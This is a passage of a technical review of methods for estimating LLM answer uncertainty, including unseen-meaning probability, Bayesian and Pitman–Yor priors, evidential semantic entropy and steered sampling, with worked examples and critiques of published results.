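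They also removed parts of the method in turn, using Llama 3.1 on TriviaQA.

| Version | AUROC, 2 answers | AUROC, 5 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.855 | 0.913 |
| No guided search | 0.823 | 0.892 |
| $K$ fixed at one more than observed | 0.812 | 0.878 |
| Bayesian estimate, same number of answers for every question | 0.798 | 0.885 |
| Same number of answers, no Bayesian estimate | 0.759 | 0.866 |

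Every part helped in this test, especially with two answers. The question-specific prior could improve detection even if its estimate of $K$ were poor, because an improbable key token is itself a sign of uncertainty and the prior adds that signal to the score.

The way Sun and colleagues labelled errors may also favour methods that measure variation. They sampled three responses to each question and counted the question as an error if any response contradicted the reference answer. A question that the model usually answers correctly can therefore count as an error because the answers vary. Under this rule, Llama 2 made errors on 98.5% of SimpleQA's short factual questions, so the AUROC of 0.959 there depends on very few correct cases.

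Sun and colleagues compared their method with four others, but not with Ciosek and colleagues' method, so it is unclear how much the new prior and the guided search improve on it. Both papers report only how well their methods detect errors, not how close their entropy estimates are to a reference value.

### Can ten answers correct a bad prior?

The sample does contain some information about $K$. With $k$ classes observed and a Dirichlet prior, the probability of the counts varies with $K$ in proportion to

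$$\frac{K!}{(K-k)!}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(K\alpha)}{\Gamma(K\alpha+n)},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. The first factor is the number of ways to match the $k$ observed meanings to $K$ possible ones. The table shows how probable the ten sampled years are for different values of $K$, relative to $K=4$.

| $\alpha$ | $K=4$ | $K=5$ | $K=10$ | $K=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
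| 0.5 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.2 | 23 | 26 |

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the sample is strong evidence against 50 meanings, because with that many meanings one year would be unlikely to appear six times. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the same sample makes 50 meanings 26 times as plausible as four, since most of the 50 could have almost no probability. Any conclusion about $K$ therefore depends on $\alpha$, which the researchers choose. Ciosek and colleagues found that their AUROC differed little between $\alpha$ values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, but they tested only one model and one question set. AUROC also depends only on how the estimates are ranked, so the entropy estimates themselves could still change with $\alpha$.

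The two Poisson priors from the earlier example show that ten answers may do little to settle the number of meanings. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and the counts alone, the prior with a mean of 2.1 gives a posterior mean of 4.7 meanings, and the prior with a mean of 12.5 gives 11.3. The first mean has to rise because four years have already appeared, but the second falls only slightly. The minimums from token probabilities would narrow the range of plausible entropies, but they do not determine how many meanings share the remaining probability.

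The matching factor also changes the estimate. Sun and colleagues' formula, as printed, omits it by treating the $K$ classes as if they had fixed labels before sampling. If four, five and ten meanings are equally plausible beforehand, updating on the ten years gives an entropy of 1.32 nats with the factor and 1.10 without it, because omitting it strongly favours having no unseen meanings. Ciosek and colleagues' approach, which only removes values that are too small, would give 1.26.

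A prior learned from other questions may not suit questions from a different source. Ciosek and colleagues did not test this, since they trained and tested on questions from the same set. Their prior also gives zero probability to any number of meanings above the largest in the training data, and no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

*Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026) proposes using the full list of answer frequencies from each related question, not only the number of answers. Each list is a candidate for the new question's frequencies, and the sampled answers determine how much weight it gets. The prior can therefore distinguish a question with one dominant answer and nine rare ones from a question with ten equally common answers. The method still depends on having a related question with a similar pattern of frequencies.

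Another problem is that, when $K$ is large, a Dirichlet prior with fixed $\alpha$ can look neutral about the class probabilities but place almost all its weight on a narrow range of entropies. Archer, Park and Pillow (2013), in *Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions*, credit this observation to Ilya Nemenman and colleagues. With a thousand classes and $\alpha = 0.5$, the entropy has a prior mean of 6.18 nats and a standard deviation of only 0.03. Updating on the ten years, six of which are the same, lowers the mean only to 6.17. Nemenman and colleagues address this by averaging over many values of $\alpha$, weighted so that all entropies from zero to $\log K$ are about equally plausible at the start.

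### Priors with no limit on the number of meanings

Another option is to avoid choosing $K$ at all. The Dirichlet process is the limit of the Dirichlet prior as the number of classes grows without bound while the total number of imaginary answers stays fixed. Calling that total $\theta$, the probability that the next answer has a new meaning is

$$\frac{\theta}{\theta + n}.$$

For the ten sampled years, $\theta = 0.3$ gives an expected unseen mass of 0.03 and an entropy of 1.04 nats, while $\theta = 5$ gives 0.33 and 2.00 nats. Removing the limit on $K$ therefore leaves an assumption about $\theta$ that matters just as much. With $\theta$ fixed, the expected unseen mass also depends only on the number of answers, so it is the same for ten identical answers as for ten different ones.

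The Pitman–Yor process adds a discount $d$ between 0 and 1, which makes a long tail of rare meanings more plausible. The probability of a new meaning becomes

$$\frac{\theta + kd}{\theta + n},$$

which rises with the number of meanings already seen. Setting $\theta = 0$ and $d = 0.5$ gives the ten years an unseen mass of 0.20 and an entropy of 1.65 nats. These happen to match the earlier example in which four further years share the remaining probability, but other settings would give different values.

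Archer and colleagues average over both parameters so that the prior on entropy is roughly flat. This lets the sample influence which settings are plausible. They prove that the resulting estimate is finite if there are at least two more answers than classes, as when ten answers fall into eight or fewer classes. They also point out that when every answer is different, no estimator can give a reasonable entropy without prior knowledge of the number of classes.

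Researchers have applied these unlimited priors to language models, mainly to decide when to stop sampling for a majority vote. *Let's Sample Step by Step* proposed a stopping rule in 2023 that simulates further answers with the Chinese restaurant process, which describes the Dirichlet process one answer at a time. The rule uses these simulations to estimate how likely the most common answer so far is to remain ahead after 40 generations. It also treats $\theta$ as unknown and updates it from the number of distinct answers so far.

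Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025), in *Best-of-∞*, use a Dirichlet process with $\theta = 0.3$ and stop sampling when the evidence passes a threshold for concluding that the leading answer is the one the model gives most often. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B was as accurate on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, with an average of three answers per question as with a fixed ten, and an average of about ten matched a fixed hundred.

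Majority voting is less sensitive to the prior than entropy estimation is. An unseen answer changes the vote only if it is more common than the current top answer, so a thousand very rare answers would make almost no difference, however much they added to the entropy.

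## Measuring unsampled probability from token likelihoods

The Bayesian methods use token probabilities to narrow a belief about the meaning classes. A simpler calculation uses the same probabilities and needs no prior. It subtracts the total probability of the sampled answers from one, which gives the probability of all the answers the model could have written but did not.

### Subtracting the sampled answers from one

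Let $A$ be the set of distinct word sequences in the sample. The unsampled probability is

$$R = 1 - \sum_{s \in A} p(s \mid x).$$

Each distinct sequence counts once, however many times it appeared. This method calculates the unsampled probability rather than estimating it statistically, so ten answers are enough to distinguish one in a hundred from one in a million, which Good–Turing cannot do with so few.

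The unseen mass covers only meanings that did not appear. The unsampled probability $R$ also includes new wordings of meanings that did appear, so it is an upper limit on the unseen mass. In the earlier example, the sampled answers for the four years have a total probability of 0.80, so $R$ is 0.20 and the unseen mass is between 0 and 0.20. This limit is certain, whereas the statistical bounds for ten answers allowed any value up to 1.

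The subtraction works only if the possible sequences are mutually exclusive and their probabilities add up to one. In their 2025 paper, Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues show how two common shortcuts break this condition. In their example, a model is asked where St. Peter's Basilica and the Sistine Chapel are. It starts with "vatican" with probability 0.8. It then either stops by generating the end-of-sequence token, with probability 0.6, or adds "city", with probability 0.4, and always stops after that.

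If we include this token, "vatican" has a probability of $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$ and "vatican city" has $0.8 \times 0.4 \times 1 = 0.32$, which leaves 0.20 for all other answers. If we omit it, "vatican" gets 0.8, which is the probability that the answer *starts* with "vatican" and so already includes "vatican city".

The other shortcut is length normalization, which replaces the product of the token probabilities with their geometric mean so that long answers do not score lower just for being long. These averages are not probabilities and need not add up to one.

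| Calculation | "vatican" | "vatican city" | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the end-of-sequence token | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Without it | 0.80 | 0.32 | −0.12 |
| Without it, length-normalized | 0.80 | 0.57 | −0.37 |

### Detecting errors from a single answer

Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues used $R$ alone as an uncertainty score for Falcon-40B-Instruct on 500 TriviaQA questions. It detected wrong answers about as well as predictive entropy. It also worked as well with one sampled answer as with several, while semantic entropy and plug-in entropy needed more answers. The length-normalized version of $R$ without the end-of-sequence token got much worse as the number of answers grew.

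With one answer, $R$ is one minus that answer's probability, so ranking questions by $R$ is equivalent to ranking them by that probability. The single-answer result therefore shows that a model's improbable answers tend to be wrong, as the Bayesian estimate with one answer also did, but it is not separate evidence that the unsampled answers matter.

When the samples contain several answers, $R$ ignores how the sampled probability is divided among them. If a model gives two contradictory answers with probability 0.5 each, $R$ is zero once both have appeared, the same as for a model that always gives one answer. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues acknowledge that the score misses this kind of uncertainty and suggest using evidence theory to combine it with entropy.

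### Assigning probability to sets of meanings

Evidence theory, also called Dempster–Shafer theory, can assign probability to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. This suits the unsampled probability, because its size is known but the meanings it belongs to are not.

The theory starts with a list $\Theta$ of mutually exclusive possibilities, called the frame of discernment. A mass function $m$ gives each subset of the list a number from 0 to 1, and these numbers add up to one. The mass on a set is the probability that we know the truth is in that set and nothing more specific. Two sums then give the lowest and highest probability that a set $A$ could have:

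$$\mathrm{Bel}(A) = \sum_{B \subseteq A} m(B), \qquad \mathrm{Pl}(A) = \sum_{B \cap A \neq \varnothing} m(B).$$

The lower and upper bounds on an answer's probability are called belief and plausibility. *InfoGatherer* (2026), which applies the theory to gathering information from documents and users, calls the mass on the whole list "ignorance". In the example of the four years, the answer 1847 has a mass of 0.48 and the whole list has 0.20. The probability of 1847 is between 0.48 and 0.68, depending on how much of the 0.20 belongs to unsampled sequences that are other ways of saying 1847.

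Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, use the unsampled probability in an uncertainty score. They sample answers and group those that imply each other, as semantic entropy does, but they also record implications that hold in only one direction. For example, "Queen Elizabeth II" implies "Queen Elizabeth", but not the reverse, so they treat the vaguer answer as a set containing Elizabeth II and any other Queen Elizabeth. They give each observed class the total probability of its sampled wordings. They assign the unsampled probability to the whole list of possible meanings, since it could belong to any of them, seen or unseen.

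To compute an entropy, they then have to convert the masses into ordinary probabilities. They use the pignistic rule, which divides the mass on each set equally among its members:

$$\mathrm{BetP}(\theta) = \sum_{A \ni \theta} \frac{m(A)}{|A|}.$$

Evidential semantic entropy is the Shannon entropy of these probabilities. Unlike ordinary semantic entropy, it does not rescale the sampled probabilities to add up to one.

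### The coronation example

In the paper's worked example, the question is whose coronation William Walton wrote the march "Crown Imperial" for. The five sampled answers are "george vi", "george VI", "queen elizabeth ii", "queen elizabeth" and "edward viii". In one case their probabilities are 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so the unsampled probability is 0.2. In the other case each probability is half as large, so the unsampled probability is 0.6.

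The frame has five members. The table shows the probabilities that the pignistic rule gives them.

| Meaning | $R = 0.2$ | $R = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| George VI | 0.540 | 0.370 |
| Elizabeth II | 0.190 | 0.195 |
| Another Queen Elizabeth | 0.090 | 0.145 |
| Edward VIII | 0.140 | 0.170 |
| Anyone else | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| **Entropy (bits)** | **1.83** | **2.20** |

When $R$ is 0.2, for example, Elizabeth II gets 0.10 from the answer that names her, 0.05 as half of the vaguer answer, and 0.04 as a fifth of the unsampled probability. (The entropies here are in bits. One bit is 0.693 nats.)

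Ordinary semantic entropy is the same in both cases, because rescaling gives the four classes probabilities of 0.625, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.125 either way. Merging the two spellings of George VI, as the method requires, gives an entropy of 1.55 bits. The paper instead reports 2 bits, which is the entropy of the five separate strings. This error makes the new score appear to lower the uncertainty when $R$ is 0.2, although it actually raises it in both cases.

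The new score can also rank questions on which all the sampled answers agree. The frame then has two members, the observed meaning and everything else, and the second receives $R/2$. The paper gives two such questions from TriviaQA, both with a semantic entropy of zero. Falcon-40B-Instruct wrongly named Charles Dickens, instead of Wilkie Collins, as the creator of the fictional Sergeant Cuff, with an unsampled probability of 0.202 and a new score of 0.47 bits. It correctly gave albedo as the astronomical term for reflectivity, with an unsampled probability of 0.099 and a score of 0.28 bits. Two chosen examples are weak evidence, but no count-based correction could have separated these questions.

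### Results for ten models on four question sets

Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues tested the score on ten models with 7 to 40 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Half were base models and half were tuned to follow instructions. The questions came from TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions (real Google searches) and SVAMP (arithmetic word problems). They tested each model on 500 questions from each set, sampled five answers per question, and asked for answers as brief as possible.

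The new score had a higher AUROC than token-probability semantic entropy in 37 of the 40 comparisons, a lower AUROC in two, and the same AUROC in one. The average gain was 0.018. The table shows the mean AUROC of several scores, calculated from the paper's results.

| Score | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in entropy | 0.772 | 0.763 |
| Token-probability semantic entropy | 0.782 | 0.767 |
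| Unsampled probability alone | 0.780 | 0.731 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.786 | 0.776 |
| Evidential semantic entropy | 0.802 | 0.784 |

The unsampled probability alone did as well as semantic entropy on the base models but clearly worse on the instruction-tuned ones. Combining it with the disagreement between answers did better on average than either measure alone for both kinds of model. The combination improved error detection more consistently than the count-based corrections did, but it requires token probabilities.

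The gain is still small compared with the uncertainty in each result. Most of the individual AUROCs have bootstrap intervals of about ±0.02 to ±0.04, at an unstated confidence level, so the case for the method depends on how consistently it outperformed the other methods. The paper reports that the method's win rates are statistically significant overall, but the test treats the 40 comparisons as independent, even though the models come from three families and share four question sets. Among instruction-tuned models, the method's advantage over kernel language entropy was not significant.

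It is also unclear which part of evidential semantic entropy produces the gain, because the experiments do not test its two additions, the unsampled probability and the one-way implications, separately. They do compare the final entropy formula with four alternatives from evidence theory, all of which did worse. One of these, by Didier Dubois and Henri Prade, is $\sum_A m(A)\log|A|$. It measures only how much mass lies on sets with several members, so, like $R$ used alone, it does not capture disagreement between specific answers.

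### Unsampled wordings are not unsampled meanings

Placing the unsampled probability on the whole list avoids claiming that it belongs to new meanings. But the pignistic rule then divides it equally, which nothing in the sample supports. In the coronation example with $R = 0.6$, all of the remainder could be other ways of naming George VI, such as "King George VI". If we count each of the four observed classes as a separate meaning, the true semantic entropy would then be 0.85 bits. If sixty other people shared the remainder equally, it would be 5.13 bits. The score of 2.20 lies between these values, and we cannot tell from the token probabilities which case is true.

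The equal division also shrinks the share for unseen meanings as more meanings appear in the sample. With an unsampled probability of 0.6, "anyone else" gets 0.30 if all five answers agree but only 0.10 if all five have unrelated meanings. Good–Turing and the Pitman–Yor process instead assign more probability to new meanings when the sample is more varied. The evidential score still rises with variety because the entropy is spread over more classes, but its estimate of the unseen mass falls when it should rise.

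For the four years, the rule assigns a probability of 0.04 to other years, which gives an entropy of 1.30 nats. This is higher than the rescaled value of 1.09, but still too low if the remaining probability belongs to one other year (entropy 1.37) or to four (entropy 1.65).

*Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of how much probability unsampled wordings of short answers have. Ordinary sampling often repeats the same string: among ten answers of two to four tokens, about 30% to 50% were repeats. The paper instead uses beam search, which keeps the most likely partial sequences at each step and ends with ten different answers. On 2,000 TriviaQA questions with Gemma 3 4B, these ten answers had a total probability above 0.842 for only 22.7% of questions. For answers of up to three tokens, the share was 30% to 40%. Even ten distinct, high-probability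 wordings therefore usually leave at least 0.158 of the probability to other wordings.

Their analysis also shows when ignoring this remainder does little harm. Suppose the score is the average difference in meaning between the model's chosen answer and everything else it might say. Let $\mu_{in}$ be the average difference for the ten sequences found, weighted by probability, and $\mu_{out}$ the average for all the others. The true score is $(1-R)\mu_{in} + R\mu_{out}$. Using only the ten sequences gives $\mu_{in}$, so the error is

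$$R\,\lvert \mu_{in} - \mu_{out} \rvert.$$

If the unsampled sequences mostly express the same meanings as the sampled ones, in similar proportions, the error is close to zero even when $R$ is large. The error is large only when both $R$ and the difference between the two groups are large.

Fadeeva and colleagues found that replacing random samples with beam search improved this score's error detection for all six models they tested, averaged over six question sets. This held even though the beam version rescales its probabilities to add up to one. They infer that the difference between the two groups is modest in practice. Beam search's advantage mostly disappeared for answers of about seven tokens or more, where random sampling produced fewer repeats.

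Longer answers make the ambiguity much worse. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a fifty-token answer has 0.005. A model that always says the same thing in slightly different words would then have an unsampled probability close to 1. The pignistic rule would make all members of the frame almost equally likely, and the evidential score would approach the logarithm of their number. This happened on one of the paper's TriviaQA questions, about which mountain's peak is farthest from the centre of the Earth. The unsampled probability was 0.998 and the score was 2.58 bits, which is $\log_2 6$ to two decimal places, so the score depended almost entirely on the number of observed meanings.

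Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues therefore restrict their method to short answers. Length normalization would not fix the problem, since the normalized values do not sum to one. The method also cannot run under black-box access, because it needs token probabilities to compute the total it subtracts from one.

### Sampling settings that make some answers impossible

The unsampled probability also depends on which token probabilities go into the formula. Both papers by Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues used the restricted sampling described earlier, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. After such a restriction, the software raises the probabilities of the remaining tokens so that they add up to one. Each token therefore has one probability before the restriction and another after it.

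Hugging Face's *用于生成的工具* ("Utilities for Generation"), part of the documentation for a widely used software library, lists both "logits" and "scores" as optional outputs. Logits are the model's unprocessed predictions, and scores are the processed ones. The formula for $R$ works with either, but the results mean different things.

Suppose the answer is a single token and the model gives 1847 a probability of 0.92, with 0.08 spread over other years. The 90% rule keeps only 1847, so the model answers 1847 every time. With the processed values, its probability is 1 and the remainder is zero. With the unprocessed values, the remainder is 0.08, although no amount of sampling under these settings would ever produce another year. (For simplicity, this leaves out the end-of-sequence token.)

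The gap can grow with each token. The 90% rule removes up to a tenth of the probability at every step, so over three steps up to $1 - 0.9^3 = 0.27$ of the original probability may belong to sequences that sampling cannot reach. A remainder calculated from unprocessed values would never fall below the probability of those sequences, no matter how many answers were sampled.

The processed values are needed to estimate what the system might say next under its actual settings. The unprocessed values might be better for detecting errors, because they retain uncertainty that the restriction removes. The papers' formulas refer only to conditional token probabilities and don't specify which values to use, so two implementations could give different scores for the same answers. Temperature raises the same issue because it also changes the probabilities.

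### Declaring the possible answers in advance

Both difficulties come from working backwards from a sample. One can instead decide beforehand which answers matter and look up their probabilities. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, July 2026) proposed such a method. The user lists the possible states and the phrases that express each one. Any other response goes into an extra category called "unexpressed".

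Dixon's example is a model that assesses a patient. It gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45, "immediate escalation" 0.15, "routine follow-up" 0.25 and "insufficient information" 0.10, with 0.05 for everything else. The first two phrases both mean the case is urgent, so their probabilities are added, and the three declared states have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.10. The method rescales these to add up to one, giving 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11, but reports the remaining 0.05 separately. If this remainder is too large, the user can reject the estimate or expand the list.

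The remainder is now clearly defined as the probability of responses outside the list, rather than of responses that were never sampled. An improbable answer on the list gets its correct small probability even if the model never generates it. However, someone must know the possible answers, which is realistic for a choice between a few diagnoses but not for most trivia questions.

There may still be unlisted ways of expressing a declared state. Dixon derives a bound on the resulting error. Let $q_k$ be the total probability of every phrase that means state $k$, and $\tilde q_k$ the total calculated from the listed phrases. Two kinds of error separate them:

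- The semantic error $e_{sem}$ is the probability of phrases that the list leaves out or puts under the wrong state.
- The scoring error $e_{score}$ comes from inaccurate probabilities for the listed phrases.

Call their sum $e$. Before rescaling, the differences between $q_k$ and $\tilde q_k$ add up to at most $e$. The sum of the $q_k$, which we can call $M$, also differs from its calculated value by at most $e$. After rescaling, each of these errors contributes at most $e/M$. If $M$ is at least $m_0$, and $e$ is smaller than $m_0$, then

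$$\sum_k \lvert \tilde p_k - p_k \rvert \;\le\; \frac{2e}{m_0},$$

where $p_k$ and $\tilde p_k$ are the rescaled probabilities. With a total error of 0.03 and a declared probability of at least 0.80, the bound is 0.075. If the declared probability may be as low as 0.20, the same error gives a bound of 0.30. Rescaling thus magnifies small mistakes when most of the probability is outside the declared states, which is also why it is risky in semantic entropy.

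When the unlisted remainder $R$ is small, it matters little whether it consists of new wordings of listed meanings or of new meanings. Suppose every listed phrase is under the right state and has an exact probability, so that missing wordings are the only possible error. Their probability cannot exceed $R$, so the bound cannot exceed $2R$. In the patient example, $R$ is 0.05 and the bound is at most 0.10, so the estimate is fairly accurate whatever the remainder consists of. If $R$ were 0.6, the bound could be as high as 1.2, which is little help when the largest possible difference is 2. The question of whether the remainder consists of new wordings or new meanings would then matter and remain unresolved.

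Checking the list itself is harder. Dixon notes that repeating the measurement cannot reveal a phrase in the wrong group, because the same mistake recurs each time. A commercial service may also return only the most likely tokens at each position. Dixon treats the probability of a phrase missing from this output as unknown rather than zero.

### What the declared-answer experiments tested

One of Dixon's experiments classified 200 short market commentaries as "Risk-on", "Mixed", "Risk-off" or "Unsure". Choosing the state whose phrases were most probable was right 88.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% when using probabilities that the same model wrote out as numbers. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 1.1 to 12.6 percentage points.

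Another experiment used 520 artificial scenarios per model with known correct probabilities for three states. The models were GPT-4.1-mini and one that the paper calls GPT-4.0-mini. They had to answer with one of three codes, and the remainder, meaning the probability outside these codes, was always below two in ten million. The experiment confirms that the calculation works when the list is complete by design, but it could not show whether a larger remainder gives a useful warning. A required format can also hide the answers that an open-set estimate should detect. If the model would otherwise have named a fourth possibility, the format moves that probability onto the three permitted codes, and the remainder stays near zero.

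Even with nearly all the probability accounted for, the entropy of the phrase probabilities had almost no correlation with the entropy of the correct probabilities (about −0.001). After Dixon fitted a correction on scenarios with known answers, the correlation rose to 0.74 on new scenarios. Ordinary rewording of the prompt changed the corrected estimates by less than a preset margin in 93.8% of cases for one model and 100% for the other. These figures fell to 70.8% and 81.3% when the prompt gave the same information but put the evidence before the definitions of the states.

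## Prompting a model for answers it has not yet given

Adding up the sampled answers' probabilities, computed from their token probabilities, and subtracting the total from one gives the probability of the missing answers but doesn't identify them. Other methods search for those answers by changing the prompt or how the model generates text. These changes also alter how often each answer appears, so an uncertainty estimate has to correct for them.

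### Replacing the tokens that carry the meaning

Aichberger and colleagues' Semantically Diverse Language Generation (2024) starts from one complete answer and searches for tokens whose replacement would change its meaning. Sun and colleagues' guided search builds on this method. In "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity", replacing "proposed" with "introduced" preserves the meaning, but replacing "Einstein" with "Schweitzer" changes it.

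An entailment judge finds these tokens. Aichberger and colleagues give it the same answer twice, and it reports that the answer implies itself. They then calculate how each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, would have to change for the judge to report a contradiction. Write $g_i$ for the resulting gradient at token $i$, $z_i$ for the token's embedding and $z_j$ for the embedding of a possible replacement $v_j$. Each replacement gets three scores:

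- The attribution score, $\lVert z_i \odot g_i \rVert$, measures how much token $i$ matters to the meaning. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies the two lists number by number.
- The substitution score is the cosine similarity between $z_i - z_j$ and $g_i$. It is high if this particular replacement moves the answer towards a contradiction.
- The importance score, $p(v_j \mid y_{<i}, x)$, is the probability that the model itself gives the replacement at that point.

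The method averages the three scores, makes the highest-ranked replacement, keeps the text before it and lets the model write the rest. The next answer uses the next replacement on the list. To save computation, the method skips replacements with a probability below 0.001. If the year is a single token, the method can therefore find 1849 when its probability is 0.05, but not 1874 when its probability is 0.00001.

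Letting the model finish the answer partly checks whether it would support the new meaning. If forced to write "Schweitzer", an uncertain model might go on to say that Albert Schweitzer proposed the theory, while a model that has learned the answer might write "Albert Schweitzer didn't, but Albert Einstein did". The second completion has the same meaning as the original answer, so it adds no uncertainty.

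One example question is when the Declaration of Independence was signed. The model answered 4 July 1776 in all five ordinary samples, which is wrong according to the question set. Its five forced answers were 2 August, 2 July, 8 July, 9 July and 17 September. Count-based corrections would assign the ordinary samples an entropy of zero.

### Weighting the forced answers

Counting the forced dates equally would make the model look far less certain than it is. Importance weighting is the standard correction for samples drawn from the wrong distribution. If answers come from a distribution $q$ instead of the model's own distribution $p$, each one counts in proportion to $p/q$:

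$$p(c \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[y^n \in c]\,\frac{p(y^n \mid x)}{q(y^n \mid x)}.$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[y^n \in c]$ is 1 if answer $n$ belongs to meaning class $c$ and 0 otherwise. The method changes only one step, where it inserts token $y_t$ with certainty instead of leaving it to chance. Aichberger and colleagues therefore use

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)},$$

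so the weight $p/q$ is simply the probability of the forced token.

In the example of the model with five possible years, let 1850 be the year with probability 0.20. Suppose each year is one token, the model first answers 1847, and the search then forces it to give the two most likely alternatives.

| Answer | Weight | Share of total weight | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 (ordinary) | 1 | 0.735 | 0.48 |
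| 1850 (forced) | 0.20 | 0.147 | 0.20 |
| 1848 (forced) | 0.16 | 0.118 | 0.16 |

Counting the three answers equally gives an entropy of 1.10 nats and using the weighted shares gives 0.76, but the true value is 1.37. The weights of the two forced years are in the right proportion to each other, but 1847 has a weight of 1 even though the model gives it less than half the time. Two years are still missing, and rescaling the weights assigns their probability to the three years found. The method makes it less likely that a sample misses a meaning, but the estimate remains closed-set.

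The formula for $q$ also assumes that the search would have picked the same position to change no matter how the original answer ended. Aichberger and colleagues call this a strong assumption that needs further investigation. In their experiments, they combined the weights with the probabilities of whole answers, so their scores are not exactly the average shown here.

### More meanings without much better detection

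Aichberger and colleagues tested four OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. The table gives the mean AUROC over the four models, with ten answers per question. Diverse beam search is an older method that encourages different wordings.

| Question set | Ordinary sampling | Diverse beam search | Forced replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.847 | 0.733 | 0.921 |
| CoQA | 0.758 | 0.711 | 0.758 |
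| TriviaQA | 0.824 | 0.827 | 0.831 |

The gain was large on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions with whole-sentence answers, and small or absent elsewhere. On CoQA, the forced answers contained 74% more meaning classes than ordinary ones, yet the average AUROC did not change. Finding meanings that a sample missed therefore improves detection only if those meanings have more weight on questions the model gets wrong than on those it gets right.

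The method reduced the number of arithmetic operations by at least 15% to 33% on average, depending on the question set, because it reuses the text before each replacement.

### Penalizing answers that resemble earlier ones

Each forced replacement starts from the same first answer, so two later answers can still repeat each other. Park and Cho (2025), in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, instead compare each new answer with all the earlier ones while the model is writing it. At each step, they lower the score of tokens that make the text resemble an earlier answer:

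$$\log \tilde q(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \lambda \max_{s \in S} E(y_{\le t}, s).$$

$S$ is the set of earlier answers, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $E$ is the average probability that the partial answer and an earlier answer imply each other. Ordinary entailment models are designed for complete sentences, so Park and Cho trained a small part of DeBERTa to handle unfinished text. They start with no penalty and raise $\lambda$ automatically when the resemblance exceeds 0.3.

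They then weight each complete answer by $w_i = p(s_i)/q(s_i)$, where $q$ is $\tilde q$ rescaled, and divide by the total weight. Suppose a model gives one year with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, and the first answer sampled is the more likely year. A penalty of 1.39 on repeating it makes the two years equally likely in the next draw. The less likely year then appears half the time with a weight of $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$, so its average contribution is $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$, the probability that the model gives it.

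After two answers, the weighted entropy estimate averages 0.30 nats, compared with 0.14 for ordinary sampling and a true value of 0.50. Once both years have appeared, the penalty applies to them equally, so it no longer affects the choice between them, but it still makes any third year more likely.

Large weights can make the estimate noisy. Park and Cho measured this with the effective sample size, the number of ordinary answers that would be about as informative as the weighted sample. It stayed above 0.4 times the number of answers, so sixteen steered answers were equivalent to more than six ordinary ones by this measure. They also describe another correction meant to reduce noise, but their printed formula for it always equals zero because it sums weighted deviations from an average that uses the same weights.

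The tests covered CoQA, TriviaQA, AmbigQA and TruthfulQA, with sixteen answers per question. All the methods were compared on eleven combinations of model and question set, where the mean AUROC was 0.806 for steered sampling, 0.775 for forced replacements and 0.718 for ordinary sampling. The standard deviations of the individual results ranged from 0.02 to 0.11, so many of the differences between methods on individual combinations are uncertain.

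The comparison may also favour steering. Park and Cho ran ordinary sampling at temperatures of 1 and 2, whereas Aichberger and colleagues searched five temperatures for the best one. Park and Cho also had to adapt the forced-replacement method to models whose vocabulary differs from the judge's, and they suspect their simplified version is weaker than the original.

Steering can produce nonsense as well as valid answers that ordinary sampling missed. Park and Cho asked Llama 3 (8B) for one way to measure the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe expands. Eight ordinary answers named two methods, and eight steered answers fell into seven classes. One of those classes was a valid new method using the cosmic microwave background, and four were fragments or nonsense, such as "Find the word answer (WA). I think. Haha". Counting all seven classes equally would treat the nonsense as uncertainty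 about astronomy. The weights should reduce its effect because the model rarely writes such text.

### Showing the model an earlier answer

A model may vary its answers because it doesn't know the right one or because several are right. *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, a 2024 NeurIPS paper by Yasin Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues, tries to distinguish these cases. It calls uncertainty from missing knowledge "epistemic" and uncertainty from several valid answers "aleatoric". The model first answers the question. It then receives a second prompt containing the question, a statement that the first answer is one answer to it, and the question again. If the first answer strongly affects the second, the method treats this as a sign of missing knowledge.

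Let $Q(a,b)$ be the probability that the first answer has meaning $a$ and the second has meaning $b$. Let $Q_1(a)$ and $Q_2(b)$ be the overall probabilities of those meanings in the first and second positions. The score is the mutual information

$$I(Q) = \sum_{a,b} Q(a,b)\,\ln\frac{Q(a,b)}{Q_1(a)\,Q_2(b)},$$

which is zero when the first answer has no effect on the second.

Suppose a model answers a question with each of two years half the time. If including its first answer in the prompt does not change these probabilities, the mutual information between the first and second answers is zero. If 90% of the time the model repeats the year in the prompt, the mutual information is 0.37 nats. The semantic entropy of the first answer is 0.69 nats in both cases, so entropy alone cannot distinguish them.

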